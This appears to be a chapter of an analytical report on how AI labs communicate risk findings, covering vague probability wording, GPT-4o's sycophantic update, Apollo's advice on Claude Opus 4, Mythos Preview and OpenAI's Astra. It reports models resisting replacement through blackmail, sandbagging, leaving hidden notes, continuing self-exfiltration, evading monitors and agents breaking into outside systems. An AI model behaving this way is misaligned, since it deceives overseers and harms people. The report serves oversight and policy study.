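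In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers who had the definitions in a separate table again gave estimates that shifted towards 50%, while those who saw the range inside the sentence came closer to the intended meaning. A company could therefore define "low" carefully in one chapter of a system card and still mislead people who read the word in another.

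These readers were members of the public reading about the climate, and a company's directors may interpret the words more accurately when they know the subject. Because readers' estimates drift towards 50%, vague words can also make a danger sound larger. A reader could take "low" to mean one chance in ten when the writer meant one in ten thousand.

The ambiguity grows when a conclusion combines several such words. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, another LessWrong post, breaks down Anthropic's argument in the August *Risk Report* into factors that are multiplied together. For misalignment that is severe, widespread and unknown to the company, one factor is "very low", another is "somewhat low", and a third has no stated level. Suppose "very low" means 1% to 5% and "somewhat low" means 20% to 40%. The product of these two factors could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 2%, a tenfold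 range that doesn't account for the third factor.

Anthropic gives four arguments, on pages 39 to 45, for its conclusion that this kind of misalignment is "very unlikely". Two of them support "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can together justify a strong conclusion if each would fail for a different reason, but much less so if a single problem, such as models recognising tests, could undermine several of them at once.

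### What evaluation reports leave out

A careful reader could make up for vague wording by checking how the tests were done, but reports often leave out the details. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, written by companies and external evaluators, on nine features. They gave each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a minimum and 2 for a full account, and the average score was 0.86.

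| Feature | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the methods | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |

The reports scored highest on limitations. Eighteen of the 20 included caveats, though these were usually general and not tied to particular choices of method. The reports gave readers much less information for deciding how far to trust the evaluators. Thirteen did not mention the evaluators' access or resources, and 17 did not mention how the company chose or paid them. External evaluators often omitted these details too.

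The researchers measured only what the reports disclosed, so a poor evaluation that was open about its faults could outscore a good one that disclosed little. They also chose which reports to include, all of which predate the 2026 cards. Some practices have improved since. For example, METR opened its summary on Mythos 5.2 by stating that it worked under an unpaid agreement.

A system card's length is a poor guide to its contents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 122 pages in the card that covered Claude Opus 4, two of which described external evaluations. Four Google DeepMind documents in Staufer and colleagues' sample scored between 0.56 and 1.44, so practice varied widely even within one company. Sometimes companies publish no document at all. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI had decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1,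 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

Anthropic's detailed February 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low", and the company gave METR unpublished material so that it could check that part of the report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR was disputing the argument, and did not have to show that the risk was higher. The reviewers worded their objection plainly even though they were uncertain themselves.

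### Why writers hedge

Uncertainty is the most respectable reason for hedged wording. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and the tests are becoming less informative. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction, and that models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for those tests to measure further progress. Even METR, which has no model to sell, was unsure whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate research, writing "we are uncertain, but think it's unlikely".

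Hedging also protects a company legally. If it publishes a probability of one in a thousand and a disaster follows, a court may ask how it calculated that number. California forbids developers to make false statements about catastrophic risk, and "low" is harder to prove false than a number. A rule meant to make companies honest could therefore make their wording vaguer. Their lawyers' advice is private, so outsiders can't tell how often it changes the text.

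Commercial interest pushes in the same direction, because customers read these documents before they buy. Staufer and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to influence how evaluators report on them. But this can't explain everything that companies publish. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted that his initial scepticism of the reports had been wrong, because the company was disclosing alarming findings that it did not have to publish. He added that this held only if the company wasn't leaving out the worst ones.

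These problems get worse when a document has many authors. Kent's colleagues could approve the same sentence because each of them read his own odds into it. If they had needed to agree on a number, they would have quickly found that they disagreed about whether war was likely. Researchers, managers and lawyers all work on a system card, and a phrase they can all accept may survive because it commits none of them to anything. The mismatch between the summary and section 2.4 in the Mythos 5 card shows how easily two parts of a long document can become inconsistent.

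### Whether a probability range would be better

A hedged statement can be the most accurate one available. If the evidence supports only "we can't rule this out", a developer who writes "a 4% chance" is claiming knowledge that nobody has. Readers may remember the number and forget the doubts about it, and they may mistake a figure that came from a show of hands for the result of a calculation.

A board member would learn much more from a numerical range than from the move from "very low" to "low". In an invented example, Anthropic's September card might say, "We put the chance that misaligned models cause a catastrophe in the next year at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. In June we would have said between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000." Even from a range this wide, she would learn that the estimate had risen tenfold and that the company could not exclude a risk that most industries would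 consider intolerable. She could then ask which test would narrow the range and whether to wait for it.

A system card should report how widely staff estimates of a risk vary. If one group of staff thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 and another thinks it is 1 in 100, the executive who approves the release needs to know that they disagree. A single word or an average hides this. The card should also say that the range is a judgement and give the evidence that most influenced it, none of which requires its writers to know more than they do now.

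Numbers are not always better than words. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A probability would have added little, because the company had already decided what to do about its uncertainty. It would also not be worth the effort to put a range on every minor result in a 200-page card.

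The case for numbers is strongest for the one or two judgements that a release depends on. Budescu's results suggest putting the numerical range in the same sentence as the word, where people will read it. Anthropic's staff may find it hard to agree on a range. But they have already agreed that the incidents moved the risk from one level to another, and they must have had some idea of how far it moved.

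## Two releases in spring 2025: GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4

Outsiders seldom learn what testers told a company before a release, but in spring 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed some of this for releases four weeks apart. In both cases, someone had doubts about the model early enough for the company to act before release. OpenAI launched its update and withdrew it within days, whereas Anthropic changed its model before releasing it.

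### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

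OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

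OpenAI described four kinds of check before a launch, with the user trial last:

| Check | What it covers | What it showed about the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Expert testers, who talk to the model at length | Whether it behaves well in practice | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Nothing about sycophancy, which no launch test tracked |
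| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. Some testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

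OpenAI then had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results. It launched because of the positive signals from users in the trial, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI's account uses "we" throughout, so readers can't tell who weighed the evidence or made the decision.

The decision is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in less than a year, and it didn't disclose how often testers had felt uneasy about the others. If they had worried about several updates that turned out well, another vague worry was weak evidence. OpenAI was also under pressure to move fast. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that, days before the withdrawal, an OpenAI employee boasted online that the company had never shipped an update to its main 4o line so quickly.

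The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting good results from automated tests and user trials outweigh the testers' judgment. He was right, mainly because neither the tests nor the trial could have exposed the model's sycophancy, so the good results were almost no evidence about whether the testers were correct. The automated tests didn't measure sycophancy. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it, so a more flattering model would tend to do better.

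Even a tester who can't explain a doubt can turn it into a request. An invented message to the person approving the launch might read:

> Four of the six testers think this update feels wrong, and we can't yet say why. None of our tests would detect a change in how the model treats people. Please hold the launch for three days while we reread our conversations with it. If you would rather go ahead on Thursday, please tell us why by noon tomorrow.

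The senders of this message admit that they don't know how serious the problem is. But the executive would then have had to weigh a three-day delay against an unexplained doubt, a much easier choice than whether to abandon an update that users liked.

OpenAI responded by promising to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. Previously, OpenAI had mostly used tests for deception and hallucination to track progress, and the results had not directly blocked launches. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

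The change gave testers' doubts more weight but didn't give testers a veto. OpenAI didn't state how strong a doubt had to be or who would decide. A release now requires approval of the model's behaviour, as OpenAI promised in 2025, as well as the advisory review and leadership decision that Samadi describes.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. During training, it had tested several snapshots (versions of the model saved at different points). It hired Apollo Research, an external evaluator that studies deception by AI models, to look for blind spots in Anthropic's assessment, and Apollo tested an early snapshot.

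Anthropic printed Apollo's summary in the system card. Apollo had found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also underperform on purpose when it found that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

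Apollo thought that the attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the model schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Apollo gave that advice to Anthropic, which had the power to follow it. The card doesn't name the recipient or give a date. The advice may have gone directly to the chief executive, or only to the team that commissioned the tests.

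Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour. They attributed most of it to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful system prompts (system prompts are instructions that a developer supplies at the start of a conversation). An early snapshot searched for weapons-grade nuclear material when given a system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for illegal online markets. While investigating, the staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to training. According to Anthropic, the released model would very rarely obey such prompts.

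Apollo's results covered only the early snapshot. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no results from the same tests on the released version. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, and believed that the model's behaviour was "now roughly in line with other deployed models".

That belief may have been correct. Many of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the scenarios included unconvincing details such as a company called SocialMedia Co., so a high rate of deception in them didn't imply a high rate in ordinary use. But Anthropic considered the increase since its previous model "highly concerning", and thought that obedience to harmful prompts explained the findings "largely but not entirely". A second round of Apollo's tests could have measured how much deception remained, but there wasn't one, so only Anthropic checked its own repair.

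One related problem remained in the released model. If the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic added training against this only very late. The company judged the immediate threat small because models rarely started such attempts and it expected its security to stop them.

Where Anthropic published Apollo's advice, it also didn't say whether its staff had stopped using the early snapshot. Apollo had warned against deploying the snapshot internally as well as publicly, and fixing the public version later would not have protected Anthropic's own systems in the meantime.

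### The threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

Apollo's finding didn't correspond to any capability threshold, so no rule specified how Anthropic had to respond. The company did have a rule for another uncertain finding, which concerned biological weapons.

Anthropic's safety framework at the time, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff had to show that a new model was far enough below this threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

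The tests of Claude Opus 4 gave mixed results:

| Test | Level set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for obtaining a biological weapon, written with and without the model's help | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without help; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each | Below 50% rules out the ability; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
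| 33 questions about biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
| Three days of probing by biosecurity specialists | No fixed level | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but still critical errors |

The first result, a ratio of 2.53, is uncertain because the groups contained only 8 to 10 people, though it looks reassuring on its own because it is below 2.8. Participants without the model scored 25% on average and those with it scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true averages were at opposite ends of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure. People could have cited these results to argue for either release or delay.

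The policy settled that argument because it specified in advance what would happen if the evidence was unclear. One team wrote a report on the model's abilities, and a second team reviewed and criticised it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The two had to decide whether the model was safely below the threshold, and they concluded that they couldn't rule out a crossing. The policy also required them, before going ahead, to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

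Thiokol's engineers could not stop Challenger's launch without proving that the seals would fail. At Anthropic, the burden of proof was reversed. When some staff were worried about biological weapons, their colleagues had to show that the model wasn't dangerous, and an inconclusive trial counted against the colleagues' case.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company did as a result. Separate AI models checked what users asked and what Claude answered, and blocked a narrow range of material about biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to report ways around these checks. It also made the model harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, this involved more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems where the model was stored.

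Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the danger more bluntly than the system card did. According to a copy of the Obsolete article on the Effective Altruism Forum, he told TIME that somebody could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. A reader would understand his warning much faster than a sentence about an ability that the company "cannot clearly rule out".

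The rule was only partly responsible for the safeguards. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection even if it had not established that this was necessary. The safeguards were therefore ready when the results came in, and Anthropic could still sell Claude Opus 4. If they had been months away, the policy would have required Anthropic to adopt equally protective temporary measures or, if it could not, to withdraw the model, which executives would have found much harder to accept.

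Such a rule also becomes harder to follow as models improve and fewer dangers can be ruled out. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that another threshold, for automating AI research, was increasingly difficult to rule out, and that doing so involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to meet the recommendations alone. Its reason was that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones could set the pace. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post on the same forum, adds that Anthropic had always been able to revise its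 commitments.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December, requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each Risk Report and promptly share it with the board and the trust. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In 2025 the company had to notify the board of a decision to deploy before going ahead, but the present policy links the board's notification to periodic reports. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risks from other developers.

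Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can catch up. The process for general releases is therefore little used for now.

### How the blackmail test reached the public

The system card's most famous finding came from a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

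In 84% of runs, the model tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair, even when the emails described a more capable replacement that shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values. Anthropic explained that the model strongly preferred ethical methods, such as sending pleas to decision makers, and that the scenario deliberately limited it to blackmail or accepting its replacement.

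This account is on page 28 of the card, under a heading that also appears in the table of contents. The summary four pages earlier also mentions blackmail, but describes such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit". That description and the 84% figure can both be true, since few real conversations resemble the scenario, but someone who read only the summary would probably not have expected a figure that high.

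Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) appeared the day after the release of Claude Opus 4. Axios noted that the model had first tried less drastic measures and that Apollo had tested an early version. But it cut off a quotation from Apollo just before the remark that the malicious programs, fabricated documents and hidden notes would probably not have worked. Quartz included Anthropic's explanation that the scenario left the model no other way to survive. Willison recommended the system card to his readers on 25 May and observed that it was nearly three times as long as the one for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

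The story returned in February 2026, when the campaign group ControlAI posted a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, speaking at the Sydney Dialogue conference. She said that a model facing shutdown could blackmail the engineer responsible. When the host asked whether the model had also been "ready to kill someone", she said yes and called it "obviously a massive concern". According to Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral*, the clip had 3.7 million views. Anthropic responded that the behaviour had occurred in controlled, deliberately extreme simulations and that no real person had been threatened.

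Green asked why a company that knew of such behaviour had disclosed it "in the footnotes of a system card" rather than in a separate warning. He compared the case to that of a car maker that finds a dangerous airbag in a crash test and has to write to every owner in plain language.

The charge that Anthropic buried the finding is weak, because the finding was in the main text and in the news within a day. Later in 2025, Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several companies. Green reports that in one standard scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time. Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards because of the biological-weapons results, although Green presents them as a response to Apollo's advice.

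He is more persuasive about who needed to know. A business deciding whether to let Claude manage its email would have had to find the relevant paragraph itself. Anthropic could have addressed such customers directly, as it did elsewhere in the same card. There it recommended caution with prompts such as "take initiative", since the model might respond to apparent wrongdoing by locking users out of systems or emailing the police and the press. Anthropic gave no comparable advice in the passage on blackmail.

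A car recall is an imperfect comparison because it concerns a defect in cars people already drive. Anthropic had seen no blackmail in real use, and a letter to every customer might have caused more alarm than the danger justified. A short notice to businesses that gave Claude access to private messages would have been more useful. It could have asked them to have a person approve anything Claude sent.

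### Why the doubts had different effects

The four tests of an explicit warning separate the testers' doubts from the two findings that Anthropic acted on:

| Test | OpenAI's testers | Apollo's advice | Anthropic's biological-weapons finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named recipient able to act | Whoever approved the launch knew of the doubts, but OpenAI doesn't name them | Anthropic, with no person named | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
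| Likelihood and severity | Neither | Very frequent scheming in tests, but not capable of catastrophe | Catastrophic harm, with no probability |
| Action requested | None disclosed | Don't deploy this version | Stronger safeguards, as the policy required |
| In time, with an answer on record | In time; OpenAI explained its decision after withdrawing the update | In time; Anthropic answered in the system card but had no retest | In time; Anthropic published the decision and its reasons |

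Apollo's advice came close to an explicit warning. Its clearest advantage over the doubts of OpenAI's testers was that Apollo recommended a specific action. Anthropic could accept or reject the advice not to deploy the snapshot, while OpenAI could note that its model felt slightly off and carry on. Apollo could also compare the snapshot with earlier models, which gave Anthropic grounds for thinking the problem was new.

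The evidence for the biological-weapons finding was less certain than either company would have wanted, and nobody gave a probability. The finding still led to action because Anthropic's policy had already specified the response. OpenAI had no equivalent rule for sycophancy in April 2025, so the people who approved the update had to come up with a standard while looking at favourable results from users.

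The companies also differed in how much they had to give up to act on a warning. OpenAI had to choose between launching a finished update and withholding it. It knew it could quickly restore the old version if something went wrong, which made the launch less reckless than a shuttle launch but didn't help anyone who had acted on the model's advice in the meantime. Anthropic gave up less than it appears. Apollo had objected to an early snapshot that was still in training, and the ASL-3 safeguards allowed the release to proceed, so neither case required Anthropic to withhold a finished model because of a warning.

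## Two models held back in 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Astra

A year later, both companies held back models they could have sold. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations. On 7 August OpenAI disclosed that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and released the model 27 days later.

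### What Mythos Preview did in tests

An attacker has to find a flaw in software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something its owner doesn't allow. The most dangerous flaws are zero-days, which the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. It also combined several flaws into longer attacks.

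The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. This required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Because there were only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

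Anthropic published a system card and a separate risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, both dated 7 April. At the start of the card, Anthropic described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores. It also called the model's reliability and alignment unprecedented, and said staff were giving the model more freedom and less supervision than earlier models. But on rare occasions the model had taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and earlier versions of it had sometimes appeared to hide this.

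Anthropic's risk report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dealt with the danger that the model itself might misbehave, a separate problem from criminals using it to hack. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Anyone who read only the first version could easily have overestimated how thoroughly Anthropic had tested its defences.

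### Who received the model

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by another think tank, IAPS, attributes the decision to restrict the model to Anthropic, without naming an executive. Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Participants could use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and fix them before attackers had a similar tool. They received it on 7 April, the day of the public announcement, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Large companies need time to arrange this kind of access, so some of them had probably heard about the model earlier.

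Epoch AI quotes four companies that took part: the Firefox developer Mozilla, the security company Palo Alto Networks, and the internet infrastructure providers Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services. None of them could stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model, so they weren't decision makers in the sense used here. But they could repair software that other businesses and governments depend on.

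Glasswing also addressed a problem NASA's engineers had faced, how to convince people who wanted proof. A software company might have ignored a letter about dangerous new AI models, but with access to Mythos Preview, its engineers could find the flaws in their own code. Palo Alto Networks reported that models like Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

The British government learned about the model's abilities by testing it. In its public account, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep thorough logs. It also referred them to a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. The advice was useful and specific, but it was addressed to every organisation in the country.

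The institute's first results may also have understated the danger. It reported that Mythos Preview had failed to take over a second simulated network, which resembled an industrial site. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing participants received a stronger version of the model than an earlier one, and the institute later saw the stronger version take over the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts. The first tests therefore probably used the early version. Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4 may instead have overstated the danger, because Apollo tested a snapshot that behaved worse than the model Anthropic intended to release.

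### How far the evidence supported the alarm

By June some people were arguing that Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI collected the public evidence and considered Mythos Preview's two skills separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of skill at developing exploits and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI thought the sceptics were wrong partly because they used results from the early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

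The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In April, 21 large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they reported 262% more. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending on finding flaws, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid to run them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of free software, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the model's results. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier tools.

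The curl result is hard to interpret, because so many earlier checks may have left few flaws for any tool to find. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

Anthropic's alarm was well founded for exploits but only partly supported for finding flaws. This distinction matters less to a software company, which should fix its flaws faster in either case. Anthropic also had less evidence when it made its decision than Epoch AI had in June. Two of the benchmarks that best separated Mythos Preview from its rivals came out after the first comparisons.

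### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out in advance what the company would do about a model with dangerous hacking abilities. It has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can do either of the following:

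- find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

The framework's response is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, is supposed to bring test results to OpenAI's top leadership. The group uses a Capabilities Report to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or needs more testing, and a Safeguards Report to judge whether the protections are good enough. The chief executive, or someone he has chosen, then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can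 reverse it. If a danger develops quickly, the group can handle a report urgently while its chair coordinates an immediate response with the leadership.

### Four weeks from alarm to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, says the company concluded "last night" that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. The announcement uses "we" and doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers can't tell from it who told whom that night.

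| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused Astra work that lacked the new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient |
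| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Astra finding and a break-in as reasons for the slowdown. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards, including part of Astra's. A company that hadn't just had an embarrassing incident might have interpreted its own threshold more generously.

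OpenAI moved its riskiest work into more isolated computer systems and expanded its automatic monitoring of models' actions and reasoning. The monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. These alerts have much of what a good warning needs, including named recipients, a deadline and a default action, but the framework sets no similar deadline for executives.

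OpenAI continued some training and testing of Astra under the new controls, although the framework refers to halting development. This is defensible, because on 7 August the company had only failed to rule out that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, and the new safeguards were in place by the time it concluded that Astra had. But OpenAI had to decide what a Critical standard required while trying to meet one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework, had already pointed out that the framework didn't specify a response to Critical abilities. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, and on 18 August it was still promising a revision.

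### The conditions for releasing Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give the evidence for the Critical rating. OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had developed an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official version. Astra also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

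The external evaluator Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short of the threshold, which refers to "many" well-protected systems, but it chose the more cautious reading.

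To release Astra, OpenAI had to decide that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company considered both criminals using the model and the model acting without authorisation. Its main evidence was:

- Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
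- Four private companies tried to get round the full set of safeguards, and none found a method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.
- In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend access to vetted defenders later. According to the card, an internal Safeguards Report informed both the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. So a risk finding reached OpenAI's leadership by the planned route, though the public summary doesn't describe any disagreement in the process.

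When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded, and it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating thoughts in its reasoning. The monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so the model can take a harmful action before the system intervenes. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its limitations and stated that finding no failures in tests didn't prove the model was reliable elsewhere.

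### The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its researchers. The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company had planned to release it in October. It was more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quoted Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

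OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Jain cited the model's behaviour and didn't mention a new capability threshold. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI had promised that worries about a model's behaviour could block a release, and it held Astra back for that reason in September 2026.

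### If the companies had wanted to go ahead

Both companies chose to be cautious, so these cases don't show what would happen if a chief executive wanted to ignore a warning, for example if OpenAI's chief executive had wanted to release Astra in mid-August, before the safeguards were ready.

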